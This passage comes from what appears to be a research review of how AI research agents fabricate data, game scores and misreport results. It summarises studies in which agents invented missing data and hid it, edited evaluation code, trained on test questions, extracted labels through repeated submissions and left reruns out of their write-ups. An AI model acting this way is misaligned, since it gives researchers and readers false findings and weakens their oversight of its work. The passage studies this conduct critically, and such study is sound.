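Failure rates for human and agent research are hard to compare, partly because failures can be counted per claim or per paper. Participants in the Hugging Face challenge extracted about 16 claims per paper. If each claim had an independent 2% chance of being false, 28% of papers would contain at least one false claim. A critic could cite 28% for people and 2% for agents, or the reverse, even if the underlying rates were equal. Audits also differ in what they count as a failure. SAI's score falls when a file is missing, whereas an audit of agent-written papers may count only claims that no run supports.

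Unequal access to records biases comparisons against agents. An auditor of a human paper usually has the text and perhaps the code, but not the runs that the team discarded. The auditor then has almost no way to detect selective reporting, and cannot tell an invented number from one whose script is missing. If an agent's trace log is available, the auditor can detect both selective reporting and invented numbers. Agents may therefore have more recorded misconduct partly because they leave better records. This bias does not apply to the many agent systems that release no logs.

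The choice of papers can favour either humans or agents. ICML orals are the most successful human papers, while a study of an agent may include everything it wrote, good or bad. But agents' experiments tend to be small and self-contained, so an auditor can rerun them cheaply, whereas some of the human experiments need more hardware than any auditor will pay for. A higher reproduction rate for agents could therefore mean only that they attempted easier work. By 2026 the human papers also include some work by agents, since researchers routinely use agents to write their code.

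A fair comparison would give people and agents the same questions, starting code, data and computing budget. It would record every run on both sides and include failed and unfinished projects. Auditors would apply one definition of error to all the write-ups without knowing who wrote them, and would rerun the main experiments with new seeds and fresh test data. People may report more carefully when they know their work is being recorded, so the study could find fewer errors in human write-ups than is usual.

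Such a study would also have to be large. If 20% of human write-ups and 30% of agent write-ups contained a serious error, a study with the usual 5% significance level would need about 290 projects on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The human projects would take years of skilled work. An alternative would be to give people and agents the same finished runs, including the unsuccessful ones, and ask them only to write the report, which would take a person days instead of months. This design can't detect leakage or unfair baselines introduced during the experiments, but it would compare how faithfully people and agents report results they already have.

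## Controlled experiments that give agents a chance to misreport

Even without a human comparison group, an experiment can show what leads an agent to misreport, which an audit of finished papers rarely can. The experimenters built the task, so they know the right answer, and they can repeat the task hundreds of times and change one detail, such as the order of a list or a sentence in the instructions.

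### Four tests on an invented task

Luo and colleagues ran four such tests on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. They avoided existing datasets because a language model may have seen the answers in training and could score well from memory. A model might also pick a dataset because it is famous rather than because it is easy. Instead, they invented a task and generated the data for it. A program has to learn from labelled rows of symbols which rows to accept and which to reject. Each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. The correct label depends on a hidden rule that combines several conditions, for example that the row has exactly three triangles, that its fourth symbol is red and that its number of squares is even.

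To test benchmark choice, the researchers asked each system to pick four of 20 datasets. The harder datasets had more complicated rules, more kinds of symbols or longer rows, but random five-letter names hid their difficulty, and the order of the list changed in every run. The only clue was an invented "best previous score" for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones.

The previous scores had little effect on which datasets Agent Laboratory chose. It made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four datasets on the list. When Luo and colleagues removed the scores, the figure was 79.6%. The scores had more effect on The AI Scientist-v2, which took 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the scores and 18.0% when it couldn't, close to the 20% expected from choosing at random. The AI Scientist-v2's percentages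 cover only the research ideas that named any datasets, which were 350 of 1,000 with the scores and 308 of 1,000 without them.

A reader of the resulting papers would see a method tested mostly on easy data. This doesn't establish that the system was trying to make its method look good. It chose the datasets before running any experiments, and a high previous score is harder to beat. It was also asked to explain how the chosen benchmarks suited the algorithm's strengths, which encourages a favourable choice.

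Luo and colleagues tested for peeking at test data by making some labels wrong. They used 20,000 training rows, 5,000 validation rows and 10,000 test rows, and flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, either in all three parts or only in the validation and test data. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a program that has learned the correct labeling rule perfectly will match only 80% of them. A score well above 80% means that the program had access to the flipped labels or that the agent scored it on other data.

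Each system did 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, with 71.0% against a limit of 70%. The AI Scientist-v2 exceeded it five times, and three of those scores were 100%. Luo and colleagues found no peeking in these six runs, but the systems had used only part of the data or had generated their own. Another Agent Laboratory run used synthetic data without exceeding the ceiling, bringing the total to seven of the 40 runs. Neither Agent Laboratory paper disclosed the change, and The AI Scientist-v2's papers sometimes left it out too. The reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs was faster training or prototyping, so the motive was probably convenience, but a reader would still see an impossible score presented as a result on the full dataset.

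The evidence that neither system peeked is limited. The noise ceiling would expose a program trained on the test labels, but not an agent that used test scores to choose among ten versions of a program, because on 10,000 rows that choice would raise the final score by less than a point on average.

To test whether the systems would report only a flattering metric, Luo and colleagues invented two that were equally reasonable. One is an accuracy that gives more weight to rows with more kinds of shape:

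Σ *cᵢrᵢ* / Σ *cᵢ*

Here *cᵢ* is the number of different shapes in row *i*, and *rᵢ* is 1 if the program classifies the row correctly and 0 otherwise. The other metric counts colours instead of shapes. Luo and colleagues then flipped 30% of the test labels for rows containing all four shapes, which lowers the shape metric more, or all four colours, which lowers the colour metric more. With a simple baseline program, the two metrics differed by 3.4 points in one case and 5.0 in the other.

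Each system did 40 runs. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape metric in all 20 runs where the instructions named it first, whether its score was the higher or the lower of the two. When the instructions named the colour metric first, it reported both in 17 runs and only the colour metric in three. The AI Scientist-v2 reported both in 22 runs, only the shape metric in two and neither in 16, where it used measures such as training loss instead. Across both systems, 25 runs reported just one of the two metrics, and 15 of those gave the one that the noise had lowered, whereas a system deliberately flattering its results would have given the higher one. Agent Laboratory also made its choice while planning, before it had any results. The AI Scientist-v2's substitutions were careless but not clearly forbidden, since the instructions asked for metrics "like" the two named.

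Both systems did much worse at choosing which experiment to report. Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects, picked so that they ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then made a copy of each set and reversed only the test scores in it, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. Each system's selection step chose from both versions ten times per project, making 200 choices per version. A selection step that relied on validation results would choose the same experiments from both.

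| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist-v2, original scores | The AI Scientist-v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the scores were reversed, The AI Scientist-v2 chose the experiment that was worst on validation data and best on test data almost half the time. This reversal was extreme, since validation and test scores usually agree in real projects. The figures therefore measure how strongly test scores influence the selection, but not how much that influence inflates the results in a typical paper.

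The systems' designers are mainly responsible for this fault because they gave the selection step access to the test scores. Withholding those scores until after the choice would remove the problem without changing the language model. The test therefore shows little about how a model would behave if it organised its own research. The models were also old by late 2026. The AI Scientist-v2 wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini, which Luo and colleagues used in place of a model that was being withdrawn. Luo and colleagues could identify all these faults because they had the code and logs, and they separately tested how much a reviewer can detect without the code and logs.

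### Tasks that an agent cannot finish honestly

In another design, researchers give the agent an impossible task and check whether it admits that it can't complete it. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) contains 33 research tasks, three for each of 11 kinds of misconduct. In one task, the agent must analyze machine sensor readings and write a maintenance plan, but the data file contains only column names. In another, it must use a particular commercial language model but has no access to it. In a third, it must write a complete laboratory procedure from notes with missing steps.

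Yang and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.5, GLM 5 Pro and Kimi 2.5 Pro. Each ran in a simple loop with tools for handling files and executing code. The loop had no built-in selection step that could have caused a bad result. The agent could end by submitting a report or by quitting with an explanation. They then compared the report and the trace log with a checklist written in advance.

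They classified 36 of the 231 runs (15.6%) as misconduct. Their headline rate of 34.2% also includes runs they called flawed, whose work was unsound but not misconduct. The table gives the results for eight of the 11 kinds of task, with 21 runs for each.

| What the agent might do wrong | Misconduct | Misconduct or flawed work |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a required tool or model | 7 | 20 |
| Make up for missing data | 7 | 17 |
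| Invent missing steps in a procedure | 5 | 13 |
| Present a correlation as a cause | 4 | 11 |
| Choose only easy benchmarks | 1 | 1 |
| Simplify the specified method | 1 | 1 |
| Use test data for tuning | 0 | 0 |
| Leave out unfavourable metrics | 0 | 0 |

The other three kinds concerned anomalies in data, overconfident conclusions and totals that nobody could trace to the source files. They produced 11 cases of misconduct in 63 runs. All these faults count as fabrication under the checklists, even an unsupported causal claim. Only some of the tasks, such as those with missing data, test for fabrication in the narrower sense of invented numbers.

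The agents did best where the rules of machine learning are most familiar. Two tasks reused the symbol puzzle from Luo and colleagues' experiments, one for benchmark choice and one with noisy labels, and the newer models almost never failed on tasks of these kinds. Better models or the simpler agent may explain the improvement. Unlike the rest, these tasks can also be completed honestly.

In one missing-data task, Claude was given the empty sensor file and reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature readings, and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that were not in the data. In a task about shops, each month's advertising budget was a fixed share of the previous month's sales, so sales drove advertising. Gemini mentioned a possible correction for this in a code comment, then used a simpler method and claimed a return on advertising of about 1,099%. Yang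 and colleagues interpret this as recognising a flaw and suppressing it. The comment makes it more likely that Gemini misreported knowingly, but one line of code is weak evidence that it understood how misleading its answer would be.

The instructions had made honesty difficult by effectively prohibiting the response that the checklist counted as correct. They forbade the agent to stop because of missing data or to ask questions, and they described quitting as a failure of the project. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the three missing-data tasks with and without this pressure, running each model three times on each task, for 63 runs per condition.

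With the pressure, agents completed 36 runs using synthetic data and hid the substitution in 13 of them, or 20.6% of all runs. Without it, they used synthetic data in 35 runs and hid it in two (3.2% of all runs). The repeated runs are not independent, but each of the six models that had hidden a substitution did so less often without the pressure. The instructions therefore had a large effect on how often agents disclosed synthetic data, but almost no effect on how often they used it.

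Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining cases of invented data to a built-in preference for completing tasks. This is plausible but unproven, because even the milder instructions demanded a full report with figures. The tendency also wasn't universal. The run-by-run tables record no synthetic data for GPT-5.2 in either condition, although Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that all seven models generated it. Under pressure, no model invented data in the one task that supplied a week of real measurements, which was enough for a limited analysis.

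Synthetic data do much less harm when agents disclose them, and they can be useful for demonstrating how an analysis would work. But Yang and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged using synthetic data in a limitations section and left their findings and recommendations unchanged. A manager who read only the recommendations would still service machines based on invented readings.

The sample is small, with three tasks of each kind, and the authors graded the results themselves without measuring how often two graders agreed. The benchmark also lacks matched versions of the impossible tasks that an agent could complete, so a model that gave up too easily would score well. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by pairing each of 18 misconduct cases with a nearly identical legitimate one,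 though it used multiple-choice questions instead of having models run experiments. When automated notices from an institution put pressure on the models, the average score on misconduct cases fell only from 74.8 to 73.5 out of 100, but the score on legitimate cases fell from 75.3 to 61.4. Much of the decline came from models objecting to acceptable research, which a test with only misconduct cases would miss.

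### Agents that can alter the evaluation or exploit the data

An agent can also misreport a score by changing the code that calculates it. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested agents on three ordinary machine learning tasks: assessing credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. The instructions asked for a better score and did not mention tampering. In one condition, agents could edit the evaluation code and their training programs could read held-out data. Two other conditions each blocked one of these routes, and a fourth blocked both. Two language models each ran 240 episodes in every condition, for a total of 1,920.

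In Atinafu and Cohen's experiments, agents tried to change the evaluation code in about half of the episodes but never tried to train on held-out data. When agents could edit the evaluation code, half of the episodes ended with a compromised score, and the reported scores tended to be higher than the true ones. No episode ended with a compromised score when a protected copy of the code did the scoring. Atinafu and Cohen also ran scripted attacks, which always succeeded unless both the evaluation code and the held-out data were protected. Neither protection stops the kind of attack that the other is meant to prevent.

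The 50% rate is a poor guide to current agents. The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, both far weaker than the models people now use for research. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the evaluation program as an attempt, so a clumsy rewrite counts as much as deliberate tampering. They also pooled two agent designs, so the rate could mean that both tampered about half the time, or that one always did and the other never did.

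*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and planted the shortcuts in the data instead of the evaluation code. In one task, the agent had to predict a number for each row of a table. Several rows came from the same source, such as one user, and the same sources appeared in the training data and the public test data. Averaging a source's known values therefore gave excellent predictions on the public test but failed on a hidden test with new sources. LLM judges classified 82.5% of the submissions for this task as reward hacking. Across three tasks and seven agents, the rate was 57.1%.

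Some of these submissions can be read more charitably. Averaging each user's past values is a sensible method if a company will keep serving the same users, and in half of the runs the instructions did not warn against it. In the other half, Prasad and colleagues added an explicit rule against leakage, including this kind of overlap. The rate was 54.0% with the rule and 60.2% without it. The runs with the rule are better evidence of misconduct because the agents had been told that such a result would not be valid.

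The judges also found that most agents had recognised the shortcut in the great majority of runs that ended in reward hacking. The agents did not always recognise that the shortcut was invalid. DeepSeek V4 Pro described it as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its reward-hacking runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned its validity in 34.7% of such runs but still submitted the result.

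One task in *BAITBENCH* also limits how far the earlier findings on peeking apply. Its labels were random, so no legitimate method could predict them. The instructions allowed agents to use the test labels only through the scoring program, but agents frequently read the labels directly to compare candidate models. The judges did not count this as reward hacking if the final program did not use the leaked information, so the task's 16.3% reward-hacking rate leaves out much of the rule-breaking.

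### Why the rates vary so widely

A single sentence in the instructions can determine whether agents cheat. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. The agents had to follow the specification, but the instructions also said that a solution would be accepted only if all the tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65 to 86% of episodes, either by altering the tests or by writing code to satisfy the faulty one. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, none of seven models cheated in 280 episodes.

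Much of what looked like cheating was therefore a response to conflicting instructions. The failure to report the conflict is harder to excuse. The three models recognised it in their written reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time. These were programming tasks, but a research agent that must meet a target and follow a protocol can face the same conflict.

The choice of test affects the results as much as the wording does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best record in Yang and colleagues' experiment, with one case of misconduct in 33 tasks, while Kimi 2.5 had the worst, with 12. In *BAITBENCH* their order was reversed, with judges finding reward hacking in 69.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 20.8% of Kimi's. Kimi's rate was lower partly because many of its runs logged no experiments, but it was still only 46.8% among the runs that did. A model that admits when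 data are missing may still exploit a flaw in data it has, so neither test can rank models by general honesty.

These rates also cannot be applied directly to published papers, because the experimenters put a trap in every task, and the overall risk depends on how often such situations arise in real work. If an agent hides invented data in 20.6% of the projects where data are missing, and data are missing in one project out of 50, it will hide invented data in about 0.4% of all projects. In a laboratory where half the data files are incomplete, the same agent could do so in about 10% of projects.

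## Agents given a score to raise

Other researchers have given agents a score to raise and a budget, and let them choose their own methods, without setting traps. The agents found shortcuts that the researchers often hadn't foreseen.

An early public case came from Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist. In February 2025 it announced an agent that rewrote CUDA kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics processor, and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Within days, outside programmers tested the kernels and found that one with an especially large reported speed-up ran slower than the standard version. The agent had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels get past the correctness check. Sakana acknowledged the problem and revised its claims.

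### Rerunning the same experiment

InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, measures whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that people recently invented. The method is for post-training, the stage at which developers take a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text and train it further, for example to solve problems or follow instructions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. Two agents, one running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours on a graphics processor) to beat a strong existing method without internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

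An agent's result is the share of SDPO's gain that it matches:

(agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, an agent that reached 53.5 would have matched 35% of the gain.

Both agents struggled to make progress and began repeating nearly identical training runs. Averaging the repeats would have been good practice, but keeping only the best one inflates the score.

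According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts indicate that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them in its write-up only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up.

Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect. They barely acknowledged existing work, even where the model's reasoning showed that it had started from that work. Few of the sentences were false, and every number came from a real run, but a reader who traced each number to its run could still have reached the wrong conclusion.

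Once Owen and Bye discounted the reruns, Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye then compared scores after similar amounts of training time, and counted only the part of Sol's method that fell within the task, which excluded gains from reruns. These corrections reduced Sol's share to 15%, and even that seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had copied.

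While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models were released that had probably been trained on data including the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its write-up never mentioned SDPO, although the agent had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and then presented as its main novelty a change that had contributed little to its score. Neither agent matched the original result. InnovationEval has so far covered only one research problem and a few agents, so it can't show how often agents misreport their work. It is useful mainly for its transcripts, which show what the agents had understood before they wrote their reports.

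### A test set that agents could query without limit

In InnovationEval the agents mostly exploited noise. Agents at Anthropic found many more ways to raise a score when they could query the test set as often as they liked. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave these agents an open problem in AI safety. A small, weak model labels examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model has to learn from the labels without picking up the mistakes. The problem stands in for a future when people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

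The measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the accuracy of the weak teacher, *s* is the accuracy of the strong student after training with the new method, and *c* is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. If *w* is 70% and *c* is 80%, a student at 78% has a PGR of 0.8, and each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.1. A lucky random seed can therefore raise the PGR a lot when the gap between *w* and *c* is small.

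The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings through a forum, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in total.

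The comparison favored the agents. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also had 800 hours, while two people working around the clock for a week would have 336. The 0.97 was also measured on data that had guided the search. The agents' working environment contained no correct labels, but they could send predictions to a remote program that returned the PGR, with no limit on submissions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned their test set into a validation set.

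Some agents exploited the arrangement directly. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, picked the one that scored best on the test, used it to train the next generation of models and repeated the process. Others extracted the hidden labels. Every question had two possible answers, so an agent could submit its predictions, change one answer, submit again and see which version scored higher. The agents used this trick on the five predictions they estimated to be least certain. Five answers hardly matter in a large test, but an agent with unlimited submissions could do the same for every question. Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism would probably have blocked this trick, since correcting one answer rarely improves a score enough for the Ladder to release a new score.

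Two other datasets also had flaws. In one, the models had to mark solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong. An agent noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so it could label solutions without learning anything from the weak teacher. The other dataset contained computer programs written by various language models. An agent found a way to group the programs by the model that wrote them, then worked out which groups were more often correct. Agents also wrote and ran tests for the programs, which bypassed both the teacher and the student.

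The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Several of the tricks are sensible ways to do the task as literally stated. Running a program is a good way to find out whether it works, and taking the most common answer is a standard technique in mathematics. The tricks still count as reward hacking here because the researchers wanted to learn how to train a model on unreliable labels, and running the program doesn't help with that. The agents also couldn't use these tricks in the situation the experiment was meant to represent, where nobody can easily check the stronger system's work.

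Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks. This is probably partly because the tricks differ in how much feedback they need. Extracting labels takes at least one submission per answer, whereas a shortcut such as choosing the most frequent answer can raise the score in the first submission after an agent thinks of it.

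### What held up on new data

The strongest evidence that the agents had discovered something real comes from data they hadn't searched on. Wen and colleagues applied two methods that agents had developed for chatbot replies to the mathematics and programming datasets. They allowed changes to the methods' settings but not to the methods themselves, so agents couldn't add new shortcuts. The best method worked on both datasets. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, apparently because it relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

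The team also tried one of the top methods at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4. This method estimates how likely each of the weak teacher's labels is to be wrong, combines that estimate with the student's prediction, retrains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the process. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 with the small models. In Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result on a set of helpfulness judgements by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The team suspects that its implementation was at fault, because it had asked the model only for a one-word choice between two replies and hadn't tried letting it reason first. A single attempt with one method is weak evidence against the others, but the study has not shown a gain on a model that people use.

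A routine check for overfitting would have missed the dataset shortcuts. Each dataset came with a second test set of different material, such as AIME competition problems for mathematics. Researchers use such tests to expose methods that depend on quirks of the original data. But the shortcuts in mathematics and programming also worked on the second test sets, because the new material shared the pattern that the agents had exploited. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets, and Chen and colleagues' later Anthropic experiments hid a benchmark from the agents.

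### Training on the test questions

Violations are easier to count when researchers list the forbidden shortcuts in advance. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 graphics processor to improve a small language model's score on a given benchmark. Four starting models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations, and the leading agents attempted each combination three times. Agents could use the internet and any training method, but they were not allowed to train on the benchmark's test data, change the evaluation code, or start from a model other than the one provided.

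An LLM judge, itself an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex, enforced the rules on data and models. It read the code from each run after being told that a student had written it, and judged separately whether the student had trained on benchmark data and whether the student had used a forbidden model. Agents could look at the test questions and train on similar datasets that didn't overlap with the benchmark. They could not train on the test questions, even with different answers, and the judge's instructions also listed unclear cases of overlap as disallowed. If the judge flagged a run, the agent received the starting model's score before any training.

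In its later rounds of testing, the team found 23 cases of contamination, meaning training on test data, across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, a rate of 14%. Eight of those 12 cases involved HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems that was the target in only 12 of the agent's runs. If each case came from a different run, the agent broke the rule in two-thirds of its HumanEval runs and in 6% of the others. An average across tasks can therefore be a poor guide to the risk on any particular one. The judge also found one case of model substitution. After repeated training attempts produced garbage, an agent running Kimi K2.5 submitted the publicly available instruction-tuned version of the model it was supposed to train.

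Some of the contamination was blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to the benchmark. Two cases involving Opus 4.6 took more effort to spot. It studied which test items its model had failed and generated training examples aimed at those failures. It also trained on a public dataset that happened to include problems derived from HumanEval. A search for copied test questions could catch MiniMax M2.5's repeated questions but might miss the examples Opus 4.6 generated, because they were new.

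The agents' scores look less impressive next to a second baseline that involves no training. The starting models often failed because they answered in the wrong format. Their scores more than doubled when Rank and colleagues added a few worked examples to the prompt and removed the chat formatting. The table gives percentages averaged over the four starting models, with flagged runs already marked down.

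| Benchmark | Starting model, standard prompt | Starting model, easier prompt | Trained by the Opus 4.6 agent | Developers' own instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
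| Weighted average of all seven | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2, but a better prompt alone would have raised it to 18.1. The remaining 5.1 points came entirely from function calling, in which a model has to write an exact command for another piece of software. On the other six benchmarks combined, the trained models did slightly worse than the untrained ones with the better prompt, though the penalty for flagged runs probably explains some of the shortfall in programming.

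The study's best-known success was also in function calling. An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on this benchmark, against 67% for Google's own instruction-tuned version, partly because the agent trained for one narrow skill while Google trained for many. The same agent also repeatedly trained on the benchmark's test data, in runs with three of the four starting models. The 89% run presumably passed the judge, since a flagged run would have received the starting model's score. The result still deserves a closer check than one automated reading of the code.

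The judge's rules do not prohibit another form of inflation, in which an agent scores its models on the benchmark as often as time allows and submits whichever did best. On a benchmark as small as AIME 2025, this can produce a visible gain by luck. Rank and colleagues also note that their judge may miss violations or flag runs that followed the rules.

### How to score a run that broke the rules

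A flagged run in PostTrainBench gets the starting model's score, so an agent whose honest attempts have failed loses nothing if it is caught cheating. If the starting model scores 7.5, and the agent can't honestly improve on that but could score 60 by training on the test questions, then even with a judge that catches 90% of violations, cheating gives an expected score of 0.9 × 7.5 + 0.1 × 60, or 12.75. A harsher penalty would certainly change the rankings, but these runs can't show whether it would have changed the agents' behaviour, because the instructions told them the rules but not the penalty.

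The score of a model that cheats depends on which of its successes the evaluator accepts as genuine. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models independently, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. METR's usual rule counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which put Sol's horizon at about 11.3 hours. But the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, and according to R&D World, METR found a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before.

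### Whether higher scores go with more leakage

Opus 4.6 had the highest average in PostTrainBench, and the judge flagged it most often. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding exploits. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a strong counterexample, because it had the second-highest average, 21.6, and the judge never flagged it. There were so few agents that one developer's training choices could have produced the pattern.

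*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports a similar result from a contest to train an image classifier in the shortest time. Claude Fable, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all tried to change what the timing program measured, and Fable did so most persistently and ingeniously. Fable was also the only one to improve on the best existing training program. An agent can therefore make both real and illegitimate improvements in the same project, and a reader needs to know which of them changed the score.

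Another, simpler reason that leakage and high scores go together is that leakage raises scores. *LeakBench* (2026) tested this with agents that build models to predict hospital patients' outcomes. Hospital records contain many entries that staff add only after a doctor would need the prediction. For example, if a model must estimate on admission whether a patient will need intensive care, a record of a drug given on the third day is a leak. The study used an artificial set of hospitals, a research database with 430,000 admissions, and records of 1.94 million admissions to 14 hospitals.

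Agents chose leaking variables when doing so raised their score. Four locally run language models did this in all eight cases, across two framings of the task, and models from two commercial families did it too. When agents compete on such a score, the winner therefore tends to be one that used leaked information. PostTrainBench counters this by marking down flagged runs, but only for violations its judge detects.

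### Deceit, confusion or plain optimisation

*LeakBench* also tested forward selection, a conventional program that doesn't use a language model. It starts with no variables and repeatedly adds whichever one raises the score most. It chose leaking variables too, but this wasn't deceit, because the program has no representation of doctors, patients or the purpose of the prediction. Any effective optimiser will pick a leaking variable when that scores best, unless something prevents it, so the choice alone is not evidence of an intention to mislead. The same is true of many of the tricks at Anthropic, where the agents were allowed to submit unlimited predictions and received a higher score for each trick that worked.

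Confusion explains some of the other cases better. The function-calling benchmark in PostTrainBench is available online with its test questions in a section labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice that these were the evaluation data. The same agent also broke a rule that it could use an OpenAI model only to score creative writing. About two and a half hours into one run, it noted that it couldn't use the model to generate training data. At about seven hours, after many failed attempts, it did so without mentioning the rule. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text that the agent could see. That is plausible, but the failed attempts would also have made breaking the rule more attractive.

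Neither reading fits all the evidence. In one run, Opus 4.6 added the suffix "_custom" to the names of functions from the test and left their logic, descriptions and test cases unchanged. Rank and colleagues regard this as an attempt to hide the copying. But in another script the same model labelled two examples as exact copies of test items and gave their numbers, which an agent trying to escape an audit would be unlikely to do. Kimi K2.5 substituted a forbidden model and recorded this in the description at the top of its script. A Gemini 3 Pro agent tricked the evaluation into using a different prompt format, then told the user about it in its final message. These records suggest that agents often break rules without any consistent plan to conceal it. Models may also disagree with their users about what is allowed. Fable seemed to regard some of its tricks in the image-classifier contest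 as legitimate and others as not.

The reruns in InnovationEval are the hardest to excuse, because both agents had recognised the problem before they wrote their reports. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but it counts as knowing misreporting, at least by omission, in the sense of "knowing" used for agents here. Optimising the score can account for the reruns, but leaving them out of the write-up didn't raise the score, so something else must explain the omission. The models may have learned from human papers, which rarely list failed or repeated runs, or their training may have rewarded reports that sounded successful. Nobody has yet run an experiment on these agents that distinguishes between the two explanations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), as quoted by R&D World, acknowledges cases that went beyond omission, in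 which the model fabricated research results.

If a target score leads agents to take these shortcuts, agents without one should take fewer. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) describes how Sayash Kapoor's group at Princeton gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, six days for each, and $3,000 of computing credit. The agent had no score to raise. It had to produce a paper, which the researchers who wrote the original papers then judged. It ran hundreds of experiments, caught its own fabrications and did not engage in reward hacking. The model, tools and task all differed from those in the other studies, so the missing score may not be the reason. The papers were still poor, receiving 2 and 1 out of 6, and the agent had reviewed its own work too leniently.

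## Audits of finished papers written by agents

An agent can misreport its work even when it has no score to raise. Auditors look for such errors by checking a finished paper against its code, logs and result files. They don't plant traps for the agent, so the error rates they find should be closer to what readers of agent-written papers encounter.

*MLR-Bench* (2025), a set of 201 research tasks taken from workshops at leading machine learning conferences, found that coding agents produced "fabricated or invalidated" results in about 80% of cases. This figure counts tasks, so it doesn't show how much of each paper was false. It also combines invented results with results that were invalid for other reasons, and it describes the agents of early 2025.

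### What FabScore counts as fabrication

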